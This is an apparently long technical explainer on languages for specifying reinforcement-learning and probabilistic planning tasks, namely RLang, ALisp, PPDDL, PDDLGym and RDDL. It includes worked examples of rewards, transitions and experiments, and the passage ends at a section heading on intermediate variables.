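Programmers left parts of a policy unspecified long before RLang. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* describes Ron Parr's Hierarchies of Abstract Machines, in which a programmer writes a set of simple controllers and inserts a "choice" state wherever the right action is unclear. ALisp does this in a full programming language. *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Andre and Russell, 2002) describes it as essentially Lisp with nondeterministic constructs added.

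*A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (Marthi, Russell and Andre, 2012) gives a program for a taxi that repeatedly drives to a passenger, picks them up, drives to their destination and drops them off. The program doesn't specify which passenger to serve next or which way to turn at each step of a drive. A learner decides what to do at these choice points. Its decisions can depend on the joint state (s, θ), where s is the state of the environment and θ is the state of the running program, including which subroutine called which. The taxi can therefore behave differently on the same square depending on whether it is driving to a pickup or a drop-off.

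An RLang option without a policy resembles an ALisp subroutine full of choice points, but the two usually lead to different behaviour because their learners optimise different things. In the Minecraft experiment, the agent learns each option's policy only for reaching that option's stopping condition. Suppose one tree is 3 steps from the agent and 10 from the workshop, while another is 5 steps from the agent and 2 from the workshop. An agent trained only to collect wood quickly goes to the nearer tree and reaches the workshop after 13 steps. An ALisp learner that accounts for the whole task goes to the other tree and reaches the workshop after 7.

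Marthi and colleagues express the difference by splitting the value of a choice u into three parts:

Q(ω, u) = Qᵣ(ω, u) + Q_c(ω, u) + Qₑ(ω, u)

Here ω is the joint state, Qᵣ is the expected reward while carrying out the choice, Q_c is the expected reward from then until the current subroutine ends, and Qₑ is the expected reward after that. Leaving out Qₑ leads to recursive optimality, while including it leads to hierarchical optimality, meaning the best result among all policies that fit the program. In their experiment on a 6 × 6 grid with two passengers, the learner without Qₑ too often served generous passengers travelling to remote places. But Qₑ is often hard to learn, because later rewards may depend on nearly every variable in the task.

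A programmer can reduce the loss in RLang by choosing a better stopping condition, such as having wood within 2 steps of the workshop, but must know in advance which endings are good. An RLang learner can treat advice as a hint and later abandon it, whereas an ALisp learner must stay within the program. If an ALisp program tells the taxi to finish every drop-off before considering another passenger, the learner cannot learn to do otherwise.

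### What the learner does with "unknown"

Q-learning keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action. The entry estimates the expected return from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions afterwards. An uninformed learner typically starts with every entry at zero. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues instead use an RLang program to initialise the table.

Where the program gives both the transition and the reward, a learner can compute an entry with the standard formula

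Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Where a query returns "unknown", the formula has nothing to work with and the entry keeps its default value. Training then updates both kinds of entry in the same way. After a real step with reward r, the learner moves Q(s, a) a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). This update doesn't use the program's T or R, so a wrong starting value fades if the agent keeps trying that action.

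Partly known rows are less straightforward. If a program leaves 0.2 of the door's row unknown and the learner counts that part as zero, the entry for pushing starts at 0.8 instead of about 0.98. The learner soon corrects this difference through experience.

The default value also influences which actions the agent tries. Suppose a state has four actions, the program gives one of them a value of 0.5, and the other three start at 0. The learner will take the first action except when it explores. If it picks a random action 1% of the time, it tries each of the others about once in 400 visits, even if one of them is much better. If the program instead gives the first action a value of −0.5, the learner starts with the others. A default of zero can therefore discourage or encourage exploration, depending on the values the program supplies. RMax, another algorithm that the RLang paper tests, encourages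 exploration in every state by assuming that any action it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward.

### Lava-Gap

In Lava-Gap, the grid task from the previous section, one move in three fails and sends the agent to a random neighbouring square. The RLang program for the task leaves out these failures.

Suppose the agent stands next to one lava pit and moves in another direction, and a slip is equally likely to take it to any of its four neighbours. Each such step then has a 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 chance of landing it in the lava, whereas the program implies a chance of zero. Over five such steps, the risk is about 35%.

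To see how much this affects planning, suppose the agent's expected return is 0.8 from every square it might reach except the lava. With the task's discount factor of 0.95, the step beside the pit is worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 under the program's model. Falling into lava gives a reward of −1, so the true value is 11/12 × 0.76 − 1/12, or about 0.61. Taking four extra safe steps to avoid this one would be better, because 0.76 × 0.95⁴ is about 0.62, but an agent that plans with the program would not take even one.

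An action restriction wouldn't solve this, because forbidding moves into lava stops the agent from choosing them but doesn't stop it from slipping into lava. The author would have to keep the agent away from squares next to lava, and that could block the only route to the goal.

For a Q-learner, the error is fairly harmless in the long run because it makes the dangerous route look too good. The agent takes the route, sometimes falls in, and lowers its estimate until another route looks better. The opposite error could last much longer, since an agent that wrongly believes a safe route is bad seldom tries it. But the agent has to fall into the lava to correct the optimistic error, so such a program would be poor advice for a robot that the lava could destroy.

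The missing episode endings described in the previous section cause another error. In the program's model, an agent can walk out of the lava and collect the goal's reward repeatedly, so reaching the goal quickly is worth more than avoiding a penalty of 1. If the goal is just beyond a lava square and the way around is four moves longer than the way through, the planner's route goes through the lava. In the real task, entering the lava ends the episode with a reward of −1.

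The experiment's result is also hard to interpret because the two agents explored at different rates. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues gave the informed Q-learner an exploration rate of 0.01 and the uninformed one a rate of 0.1, so the uninformed agent took ten times as many random actions. When an agent is beside a pit and its preferred action leads elsewhere, exploration raises its chance of falling in on that step from 0.083 to 0.085 at the lower rate and to 0.1 at the higher. If the measured returns include exploratory actions, the uninformed agent would score lower even with an identical Q-table. A rate of 0.01 might not have helped it, though, because an agent that starts with no information needs some exploration to find the goal. Running both agents at both rates would separate the effect of the program from the effect of exploration.

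### The other RLang experiments

The remaining experiments cover more of the language. The Minecraft experiment tests the seven options described above. The informed agent learns both which option to choose and the four missing policies, using double deep Q-networks (DDQN), a form of Q-learning in which neural networks replace the table. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues compare it with a DDQN agent that has no options. The informed agent learns to solve the task over the 400,000 steps they plot, in what they call "stark contrast" with the agent without options.

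This is good evidence that a short, incomplete program can be enough for a task with many steps, but weaker evidence about which part of the program helps, because the informed agent has a hierarchy, a set of subgoals and three finished policies, and the comparison agent has none of these. A hierarchical agent that had to discover its own subgoals would have been a useful third case.

The full paper also includes Taxi, a grid task similar to the ALisp example, and three standard control problems with continuous states: Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Lunar Lander. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and each step gives a reward of −1. With RLang advice, the average return was −119, so the car took about 119 steps to reach the top. This is just short of −110, the usual threshold for calling the task solved.

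The experiments used five random seeds, so the standard error of an average is nearly half the standard deviation between runs. Five runs are enough to detect that one agent solves a task another never solves, as in Minecraft, but not to rank two agents with similar learning curves.

### Later RLang agents

Li and colleagues use RLang in a larger system, where neural networks process the robot's camera images and radio measurements and an RLang program uses their outputs. One policy in the program follows the strongest signal back towards its source. This works well unless the signal has bounced off several walls, in which case a neural network chooses the direction and the program replaces any choice that breaks its rule about signal strength.

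The agents trained on 15 building maps and were tested on 6 others. On the first training map, the guided agent needed 20.4 hours of GPU time and the unguided agent needed 27.7. By the last map, the guided agent needed 3.9 hours and the unguided agent 23.2. Some of this gap may come from a difference in training schedules. The guided agent saw the tasks once in order, while the unguided agent also returned to earlier tasks to avoid forgetting them.

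The tests on new maps give clearer evidence for the program itself. In the hardest cases, where the signal had bounced at least twice, the guided robot's path was on average 2.6 times the shortest possible. The ratio was 4.6 without the rule about signal strength, and 3.9 without a rule that restarts training episodes when the robot moves into an area with more signal reflections.

Part of this program goes beyond RLang's semantics. When the program replaces the network's choice, an `Effect` block multiplies the penalty by the probability that the network would have chosen the replacement. The penalty for the same step therefore changes as the network learns, which no fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) can represent, so the block adjusts the learning algorithm and does not describe the task.

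Other researchers have language models write the RLang. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists translating English into RLang as one way to give agents information about an MDP. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, this RLang advice helps train a deep Q-network and guides its exploration. With exploration rate ε, the agent acts randomly with probability ε/2, follows the RLang policy with probability ε/2 and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. The rate falls from 0.5 to 0.05 over the first fifth of training, so the share of advised actions falls from 25% to 2.5%.

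Kadkol and Wong tested the effect of bad advice on a task where the agent must use a key to open a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. They took a correct RLang policy with eight rules and replaced one or two of the rules with random actions. A network trained without advice received almost no reward. Random actions at the door made little difference, because an agent standing there eventually toggles the door by chance. Random actions during the search for the box cut the advice policy's own return from near its maximum to about 0.2. The learner still exceeded that policy's return, but it needed most of the training run to do so.

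How the learner used the advice made a large difference. When the network began by learning the values of the advised actions, its return started high but fell to nearly zero after 500,000 to a million steps. With one faulty rule, it had recovered only to between 0.4 and 0.7 by two million steps. The alternative was to learn how promising each situation was under the advice and give every action there the same starting value. That network began with no preference among actions, so it had none to unlearn. With most single faults, it reached a return of about 0.9 within 500,000 steps.

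## PPDDL: nested effects and the question of consistent rewards

An RLang program can describe only a small part of a task and still be useful, because the parser returns "unknown" for the rest. PPDDL, the Probabilistic Planning Domain Definition Language, has no "unknown" value. Planners compute behaviour from a PPDDL file alone, so taking an action in a given state must determine the probability of every possible next state, and anything the action's description doesn't mention stays unchanged.

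Håkan Younes and Michael Littman designed PPDDL for the first probabilistic track of the International Planning Competition, held in 2004. Two publications define its meaning by translating it into an MDP. *PPDDL1.0*, by Younes and Littman, is a short paper for the competition, and *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition*, by Younes, Littman and colleagues (2005), is the journal article that followed. The two definitions differ on random rewards, so a file can be valid under only one of them.

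### Preconditions and effects

PPDDL extends PDDL, a language for planning problems in which every action has a deterministic outcome. A PDDL task consists of two files. The domain file declares predicates, such as `(open ?d)` for "door ?d is open", and action schemas, which are general rules with variables. The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Instantiation replaces the variables in the predicates and schemas with objects, which gives a factored state made mostly of true-or-false state variables. With 100 rooms, a schema for moving from one room to another yields 10,000 actions.

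The door from the first section looks like this in PPDDL:

```
(:action push
  :parameters (?d)
  :effect (when (not (open ?d))
            (probabilistic
              0.8 (and (open ?d)
                       (increase (reward) 1)))))
```

In PPDDL, `when` introduces a conditional effect, which applies only if its condition holds before the action, and `probabilistic` introduces a list of outcomes with their probabilities. The probabilities here add up to 0.8, and PPDDL assigns the remaining 0.2 to an empty effect, which leaves the door closed. Pushing an open door has no effect and earns no reward, because the condition fails. The PPDDL text therefore determines both rows of the door's tables, including the open-door row that the English description left out.

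An author could instead write `:precondition (not (open ?d))`. If a precondition fails, the agent may not take the action, and applying it is an error, whereas if a conditional effect's condition fails, the agent can still take the action and only that effect is skipped. If pushing is the only action, the precondition leaves the agent with no available action once the door is open, so the author has to make that state a goal or add another action.

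The no-change rule saves a lot of writing, but it also preserves facts that an author forgot to remove. A 2003 slide by Younes, in *Extending PDDL to Model Stochastic Decision Processes*, shows a coin-flipping action. It requires the agent to be holding the coin and makes either `head-up` or `tail-up` true, each with probability 0.5. Neither outcome makes the other fact false. If a coin lands heads and later tails, it will be both heads up and tails up unless another action, such as picking up the coin, has removed the earlier fact.

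### Nested effects

Conditional and probabilistic effects can contain each other to any depth. This makes it easy to write the task from the first section in which a robot that spills its coffee may also drop its mail:

```
(probabilistic 0.3
  (and (not (has-coffee))
       (probabilistic 0.5 (not (has-mail)))))
```

Because the effect on the mail sits inside the effect on the coffee, the robot never loses the mail alone.

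Two probabilistic effects side by side inside an `and` are independent, so writing the two losses that way would multiply their separate probabilities and give that impossible outcome a nonzero probability again.

Nesting adds no expressive power, as Younes and colleagues point out, but it can make a description exponentially shorter. If a gust of wind closes each of ten open doors independently with probability 0.3, ten short effects can describe the result, while a flat list of joint outcomes would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries.

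### The expected reward for delivering coffee

In the 2005 article, each effect e has an expected reward R(e; s) in state s. The definition is inductive, meaning that it builds the value for a compound effect from the values of its parts:

| Effect | Expected reward in state s |
|---|---|
| an empty effect, or one that makes a variable true or false | 0 |
| `(increase (reward) v)` | v |
| `(when c e)` | R(e; s) if c holds in s, otherwise 0 |
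| `(and e₁ … eₙ)` | R(e₁; s) + … + R(eₙ; s) |
| `(probabilistic p₁ e₁ … pₙ eₙ)` | p₁R(e₁; s) + … + pₙR(eₙ; s) |

The article's main example is a robot that brings coffee to a user. After each delivery attempt, the reward is 0.8 if the user has coffee, plus 0.2 if the robot is dry. Here is the central part of the action, with shorter names and the parts in a different order:

```
(:action deliver
  :effect (and
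    (when (not (wet)) (increase (reward) 0.2))
    (when (and (office) (robot-coffee))
      (probabilistic
        0.8 (and (not (robot-coffee))
                 (user-coffee)
                 (increase (reward) 0.8))
        0.2 (and (when (user-coffee)
                   (increase (reward) 0.8))
                 (probabilistic 0.5
                   (not (robot-coffee))))))
    ...))
```

Suppose the robot is dry, in the office and holding coffee, and the user has none. The first conditional effect contributes 0.2. The condition of the second also holds, so its outcomes apply. The successful outcome contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The unsuccessful one contributes 0.2 × 0 = 0, because its reward requires the user to have coffee already. The omitted conditional effects contribute nothing, because they cover a robot that is outside the office or has no coffee. The expected reward is therefore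 0.64 + 0.2 = 0.84.

Listing the possible results gives the same answer:

| Result | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| The user has the coffee | 0.8 | 1 |
| The robot has lost the coffee and the user has none | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Nothing has changed | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The average is 0.8 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.84.

The 0.8 reward appears in several branches of the code because it depends on the state after the action, while a PPDDL condition can test only the state before it. The programmer has to work out which outcomes leave the user with coffee and attach the reward to each. RLang could express the same rule with one condition on the next state. The 2004 paper's version of the task rewards the robot if the user had coffee before the action, which takes a single line but delays each coffee reward by one step.

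### Translation to a dynamic Bayesian network

The expected reward is a single number, but the transition function requires joint probabilities for whole states. Younes and colleagues obtain these from a dynamic Bayesian network (DBN). A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables that depend on it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. A dynamic network contains each state variable twice, once for the present step and once for the next.

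The translation starts from a network in which every variable keeps its present value. It then changes the network according to the action's effects:

- A simple effect, such as `(user-coffee)`, removes the arrow from the variable's old value and makes the new value certain.
- A conditional effect adds arrows from the variables in its condition. Where the condition fails, the old value persists.
- A probabilistic effect adds an auxiliary variable that records which outcome occurred, with arrows to the state variables at the next step.

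The auxiliary variable ensures that the effects of a joint outcome occur together. In the coffee example, whether the robot still has its coffee and whether the user has any both depend on the same auxiliary variable, so the robot and the user can't both end up with the same cup.

The coffee task has six state variables and therefore 64 states, so a full transition table for one action has 4,096 entries. The network for the delivery action has 15 nodes: six for the present, six for the next step and three auxiliary variables, one for each probabilistic effect. The table for whether the user will have coffee has only 16 rows.

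The printed rule for effects joined by `and` has a mistake. It gives each variable the highest probability of being true that results from any one of the joined effects. When the robot hands over the coffee, the effect `(not (robot-coffee))` gives probability 0 that the robot still has it. But `(user-coffee)`, translated alone, leaves the robot's coffee unchanged and gives probability 1. The maximum is 1, so the robot would keep the coffee it has just handed over. Likewise, a robot that moved to another room would also remain in the old one. According to the article's explanation of the rule, a joined effect should make a variable false if any of its parts does. Software should therefore keep a variable's old value only when none of the joined effects changes it.

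### Contradictory effects and forbidden conditions

An effect is inconsistent if a single outcome makes a variable both true and false. Suppose a push opens a door with probability 0.8, while the wind shuts it with probability 0.3:

```
(and (probabilistic 0.8 (open ?d))
     (probabilistic 0.3 (not (open ?d))))
```

The two lists are independent, so both events happen with probability 0.24, and the effect is then contradictory. The author has to decide which event takes precedence. If the wind does, a single list can close the door with probability 0.3 and open it with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, leaving it unchanged with probability 0.14.

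Some contradictions appear only after instantiation. An action for moving between rooms might have the effect `(and (not (at ?from)) (at ?to))`, which contradicts itself when both variables stand for the same room. Younes and Littman treat such an action as invalid and leave it to the domain designer to ensure that no instantiation has this problem. In this example, a precondition requiring two different rooms is enough.

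PPDDL also restricts the use of `reward`, a numeric variable that holds the total reward since the start. Effects may increase or decrease it, but no precondition or condition may test it, and the amount of an increase may not depend on it. An author therefore can't write "give a bonus once the total reaches 10" or "add 10% of the total so far".

Without this restriction, the total would have to be part of the state, because the next reward could depend on it. Ten doors have 1,024 states, but with a total that could be any whole number from 0 to 100, a planner would have to distinguish 1,024 × 101 = 103,424 states. The restriction makes every reward a Markov reward. An author who wants the bonus can still add ordinary state variables that count progress, which makes the extra memory visible in the file.

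### A reward paid half the time

Here is the effect on which the two definitions disagree:

```
(probabilistic 0.5 (increase (reward) 1))
```

It gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and never changes the state. Its expected reward is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 in the 2005 article, but it is invalid in the 2004 paper.

The 2004 definition first expands an action into a flat list of outcomes, each with its own probability. For each outcome and each state s, it then records the next state s′ and the reward. If several outcomes lead from s to the same s′, their rewards must be equal, or the result is an error. This example is an error because the listed outcome leads from s back to s with a reward of 1, while the unlisted half of the probability also leads back to s but with a reward of 0.

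The delivery action passes this test. When the user already has coffee and the robot is dry, a successful delivery and a spill lead to the same next state, in which only the user has coffee. Both give a reward of 1, so they can share an entry.

MDP theory does not require such a rule. Sutton and Barto's function p(s′, r | s, a) can give each of the two rewards a probability of 0.5, and the expected reward R(s, a, s′) derived from it is then also 0.5. Younes and Littman's rule is stricter because it makes R(s, a, s′) the exact amount the agent receives on that transition.

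Only the average reward matters to an agent that maximises expected return, but a constant reward and a random one with the same average differ in other ways. Over ten steps, a constant reward of 0.5 always adds up to 5, while a reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability adds up to less than 3 about 5% of the time. A learning agent also needs more experience to estimate the random reward. The 2005 definition gives only R(s, a), so a simulator could use either reward and satisfy it.

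The stricter rule can also expose a mistake. Suppose the author of the door task forgets the condition that the door is closed:

```
(probabilistic 0.8 (and (open ?d)
                        (increase (reward) 1)))
```

Pushing an open door now leaves it open in both outcomes, but the reward is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The 2004 definition gives an error, while the 2005 definition gives an expected reward of 0.8 for every push. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return from a closed door rises from about 0.98 to 8.

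However, the check catches this omission only by luck. If the push always opened the door, the same omission would give a reward of 1 at every step, and both definitions would accept it. The check can also take a lot of computation. Whether two outcomes lead to the same next state depends on the current state, as the door shows, so software may have to examine many combinations of states and outcomes. By contrast, computing the expected reward for a given state takes one pass through the text.

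An author who wants a random reward can satisfy both definitions in two ways. One is to write the average, `(increase (reward) 0.5)`, which leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. The other is to add a variable, say `paid`, that becomes true when the agent receives the reward and false otherwise. The two outcomes then lead to different states, so R(s, a, s′) is exact again. This preserves the randomness but can double the number of states.

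### Goals, metrics and the missing discount factor

The effects determine the possible outcomes and rewards of each step, but the objective also depends on the goal and on declarations elsewhere in the files. If a task has a goal and doesn't declare the `:rewards` requirement, the objective is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal. One such task is Bomb and Toilet, in which one of two packages contains a bomb. Dunking that package in the toilet defuses the bomb, but each dunk clogs the toilet with probability 0.05, and the goal is to defuse the bomb and leave the toilet unclogged. Because a PPDDL agent sees the whole state, it knows which package to dunk and succeeds with probability 0.95. An agent that couldn't see where the bomb was would have to dunk both packages, succeeding with probability 0.95², about 0.90.

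If the domain declares `:rewards`, the default objective is to maximize expected reward. The goal then marks the states where the task ends, and `:goal-reward` can add a one-time reward for reaching one. A `:metric` line overrides these defaults and can restore the probability of success as the objective.

One line can therefore change the best policy. Suppose one route reaches the goal with probability 0.95 and has a penalty of 20, while another reaches it with probability 0.9 and has a penalty of 5. Both penalties apply whether or not the agent reaches the goal. An agent that maximises the probability of success takes the first route. With a goal reward of 100, the routes have expected rewards of 75 and 85, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the second. With a goal reward of 500, the expected rewards are 455 and 445, so it takes the first.

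Tasks also end differently under the two definitions. In the 2004 paper, a goal state leads only to itself, but the reward for remaining there still comes from the action's effects. Read literally, this means that an action with a reward of −1 and no other effect would continue to give −1 after the agent had reached the goal. The 2005 article avoids this by allowing no actions in goal states.

PPDDL has no way to specify a discount factor γ, which leaves the best policy for coffee delivery undetermined. In a simplified version, the robot can run through the rain and serve the coffee two steps sooner, but then it stays wet forever. Running gains 0.8 × (1 + γ) from the earlier coffee and loses 0.2 / (1 − γ) from being wet. When γ is 0.8, the gain is 1.44 and the loss is 1, so the robot should run. When γ is 0.9, the gain is 1.52 and the loss is 2, so it should stay dry. Without discounting,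 both policies have infinite returns.

The competition used undiscounted total reward, so its organisers had to design the tasks to keep returns finite. Every task had a goal, only reaching the goal gave a positive reward, and actions gave negative rewards. A "done" action was always available to stop further negative rewards. These conditions suit tasks of reaching a destination but would exclude coffee delivery, which keeps giving positive reward for as long as the user has coffee.

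### PDDLGym

*PDDLGym* turns PDDL files into simulators for learning agents and also accepts PPDDL's probabilistic effects. At each step it draws one outcome at random. If the listed probabilities add up to less than 1, it adds an outcome that changes nothing, as PPDDL requires.

PDDLGym's reward function is simpler than PPDDL's. The reward is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, regardless of any rewards the domain author intended for individual actions. The version that *PDDLGym* describes, from September 2020, also lacks conditional effects, so it can't run the coffee-delivery action as written.

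With no discount and no time limit, the expected return in such a simulator is the probability of reaching the goal, which is also PPDDL's default objective for tasks without rewards. Most learning algorithms discount rewards, which changes the objective. Suppose a risky policy reaches the goal in two steps with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails, while a safe policy always reaches it in six. The safe policy is better under PPDDL's default objective. With γ = 0.9, the risky policy has an expected return of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the safe one 0.9⁵, about 0.59, so the risky policy is better under the discounted objective and the learner will favour it.

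PDDLGym also treats failed preconditions differently from PPDDL. By default, an action whose precondition fails leaves the state unchanged, so pushing an open door has the same result whether the domain uses a precondition or a conditional effect. An optional setting raises an error instead, which is closer to PPDDL's definition.

The set of actions can change too. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the PDDL schema for a move has variables for the player, the starting square, the destination and the direction, but a person playing the game chooses only the direction. The PDDL file alone doesn't identify which variables the agent controls. PDDLGym lets an author mark them and works out the others from the current state.

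### PPDDL's current use

The probabilistic competition has since moved to RDDL. The 2023 event used the RDDL simulator pyRDDLGym, and the event's website, *Probabilistic and Reinforcement Learning Track*, has installation instructions for entrants.

Researchers still use tasks from the early competitions, partly because planners that ignore probabilities do poorly on them. A planner that treated actions as certain and replanned after surprises did best overall in 2004, mainly because many of the tasks were ordinary planning problems with some noise. Exploding Blocksworld was an exception, because each block has a 0.3 probability of detonating when the agent puts it down and destroying whatever is beneath it. The usual strategy of first putting every block on the table destroys the table by the seventh block with probability 1 − 0.7⁷, about 92%. For the problem in the competition, the best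 possible plan succeeds 49% of the time.

Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025), in *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, tested a newer method on this task and five others. The method finds subgoals by replacing each uncertain action with several certain ones, one for each outcome, as if the agent could choose which outcome occurs. It then uses these subgoals to guide a search that accounts for the probabilities. On one Exploding Blocksworld problem, the best guided version succeeded in 60% of runs and the unguided search in 48%, when both had 5,000 simulations per decision. The subgoals hurt performance in Triangle Tireworld, where every move has a 50% chance of causing a flat tyre and the direct route has too few spares. The guided versions never succeeded in more than 47% of runs there, while the unguided search succeeded in every run once it had at least 200 simulations per decision.

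Some current work uses a simpler form of PPDDL. *Online Planning in MDPs with Stochastic Durative Actions*, a 2025 conference paper by Berman, Brafman and Karpas, divides each action into non-overlapping conditions that together cover every case. Each condition has a list of outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1. The state changes in the delivery action would need three conditions and six outcomes in this form. A reader can see each joint outcome directly, and no probability is missing, but independent events again require long lists.

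PDDLGym now appears mostly in work on deterministic tasks. *NeSyPr* (2025) describes it as a standard benchmark for several kinds of planning and learning research, and *SVoT* (2026) uses it to build four of its five test domains. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build 711 problems for testing PDDL written by language models, but leaves probabilistic domains for future work.

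PPDDL's need for a complete model limits its use in robotics, where the designer may not know the probabilities and the robot can't see everything. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, list PPDDL among methods that support planning under uncertainty but require complete, handwritten models. Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *PO-PDDL*, address both problems. They use a related language that also describes what the robot can observe and believe, and they learn the models from visual demonstrations.

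## RDDL: one probability rule for each variable

RDDL, which Scott Sanner designed in 2010, describes a task with one rule for each state variable's next value, whereas PPDDL describes it action by action. Each rule, called a conditional probability function (CPF), gives the probability of each next value for every current state and action. After instantiation, the rules form a dynamic Bayesian network, the structure that also defines PPDDL's actions, and the file describes a factored MDP.

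The door with one action needs a single rule:

```
open' = if (push ^ ~open) then Bernoulli(0.8) else open;
```

Here `^` means "and", `~` means "not", and `Bernoulli(0.8)` is true with probability 0.8 and false otherwise, so the probabilities always sum to 1. The final `open` keeps the door in its old state, which a PPDDL author wouldn't have to write. Every `if` in RDDL has an `else`, so an author can't leave this case out but can still get it wrong. For example, ending the rule with `else false` would make the door close one step after it opens.

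*Introduction to Planning Domain Modeling in RDDL* (Sanner, 2018) gives a larger example, a forest fire on a grid. A cell that has fuel and isn't burning catches fire with probability 1 / (1 + e^(4.5 − n)), where n is the number of burning neighbours. This is about 0.01 with no burning neighbours, 0.18 with three and 0.62 with five. In all other cases, the cell keeps its old value unless the agent puts the fire out, so a burning cell keeps burning even after it runs out of fuel.

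Grouping the rules by variable also makes it harder to see what an action does, because its effects may be spread over the whole file. The slide with the wildfire rules includes an action called `cut-out` that reduces the reward but appears in neither transition rule, so as printed, it does not change the state.

### Conflicts, simultaneous actions and outside events

In PPDDL, a push that opens a door and a gust that shuts it can contradict each other. In RDDL both have to appear in the one rule for the door, so the author must decide which takes precedence:

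```
gust  = Bernoulli(0.3);
open' = if (gust) then false
        else if (push ^ ~open) then Bernoulli(0.8)
        else open;
```

A push now opens a closed door with probability 0.56, as in the corrected PPDDL list. Testing for the push first would raise the probability to 0.8. Sanner's slides describe a possible later version of RDDL based on effects, which would be easier to write, but they don't specify how it would resolve conflicts between simultaneous actions.

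Simultaneous actions are simple to describe in RDDL because each action is a variable too. Six elevators that can each go up, go down or stay have 3⁶ = 729 joint actions. A PPDDL author would have to list them, while an RDDL author writes rules in which each elevator's movement depends on its own action variables.

PPDDL can model the wildfire for a forest of fixed size, although Sanner presents it as a problem that PPDDL can't model. Sanner's own software translates RDDL tasks with only true-or-false variables into instantiated PPDDL. The PPDDL description would be longer, though, because nothing happens in PPDDL unless an action causes it, so the author would have to repeat the fire's behaviour in every action.

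One rule per variable doesn't prevent contradictions between variables. Suppose `at(?e, ?f)` means that elevator ?e is at floor ?f. If the author makes `at` true for the new floor but forgets to make it false for the old one, the elevator will be on two floors at once. pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Language Description*, the current reference for the language, now allows a variable to have an object as its value. An author can therefore avoid the problem by writing `floor(?e)`, which names exactly one floor.

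### The elevator rule on two floors

The reference illustrates CPFs with people who arrive at random to take an elevator up. With shorter names, the rule is:

```
waiting'(?f) =
    if (waiting(?f) ^ ~exists_{?e: elevator}
            [at(?e, ?f) ^ going-up(?e) ^ ~closed(?e)])
    then true
    else Bernoulli(ARRIVE(?f));
```

Someone who is waiting keeps waiting unless an open elevator is at the floor and going up. In every other case, a person is waiting at the next step with the floor's arrival probability. With two floors and one elevator, e, instantiation gives two rules:

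```
waiting'(f1) = if (waiting(f1) ^
                   ~[at(e, f1) ^ going-up(e) ^ ~closed(e)])
               then true else Bernoulli(ARRIVE(f1));
waiting'(f2) = if (waiting(f2) ^
                   ~[at(e, f2) ^ going-up(e) ^ ~closed(e)])
               then true else Bernoulli(ARRIVE(f2));
```

Suppose the arrival probabilities are 0.3 on the first floor and 0.1 on the second. Someone is waiting on the first floor, nobody is waiting on the second, and the elevator stands open on the first, going up. The person gets in, and both rules reach their `else` branch:

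| Waiting on floor 1 next | Waiting on floor 2 next | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |
| yes | no | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| no | yes | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 |
| no | no | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |

The rule includes no action, so people arrive whatever the agent does. This model represents waiting on each floor with a single true-or-false variable, so a second person who arrives while someone is already waiting doesn't change the state. A reward based on `waiting` is therefore the same for one person as for ten.

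### A complete domain

An RDDL task has a domain, which contains the general rules, and an instance, which supplies the objects and numbers. This domain describes any number of doors, leaving out only the opening list of language features:

```
domain doors {
    types { door : object; };
    pvariables {
        P-OPEN(door) : { non-fluent, real, default = 0.8 };
        open(door)   : { state-fluent, bool, default = false };
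        push(door)   : { action-fluent, bool, default = false };
        opens(door)  : { interm-fluent, bool };
    };
    cpfs {
        opens(?d) = if (push(?d) ^ ~open(?d))
                    then Bernoulli(P-OPEN(?d)) else false;
        open'(?d) = open(?d) | opens(?d);
    };
    reward = (sum_{?d: door} [opens(?d)]);
    action-preconditions {
        forall_{?d: door} [push(?d) => ~open(?d)];
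    };
    state-invariants {
        forall_{?d: door} [P-OPEN(?d) >= 0 ^ P-OPEN(?d) <= 1];
    };
    termination { forall_{?d: door} [open(?d)]; };
}
```

RDDL calls every variable a fluent. A non-fluent is a constant, and an intermediate fluent exists only within a step. Here the intermediate fluent `opens` records whether a push succeeds. The next state and the reward both depend on it, so the agent receives a reward of 1 exactly when a door opens. RDDL also allows random rewards, such as `reward = Bernoulli(0.5)`, but the 2004 definition of PPDDL does not allow them.

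The precondition forbids pushing an open door. The invariant, a statement that should hold in every state, requires each constant to be a valid probability. The termination block ends the episode once every door is open.

The instance completes the MDP. Suppose it lists two doors, closed at the start, and sets `P-OPEN` to 0.5 for the second:

```
max-nondef-actions = 2;
horizon = 20;
discount = 0.9;
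```

The first line lets the agent push both doors at once. The horizon limits the episode to 20 steps. The file also sets the discount factor, which PPDDL cannot specify. The best expected return is 0.8 / (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) + 0.5 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.9), or about 1.88. If the first line allowed only one action at a time, the agent would do best to push the easier door until it opened and then the other, for an expected return of about 1.77. The domain file therefore doesn't fully specify the task.

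### Intermediate variables and the ban on cycles

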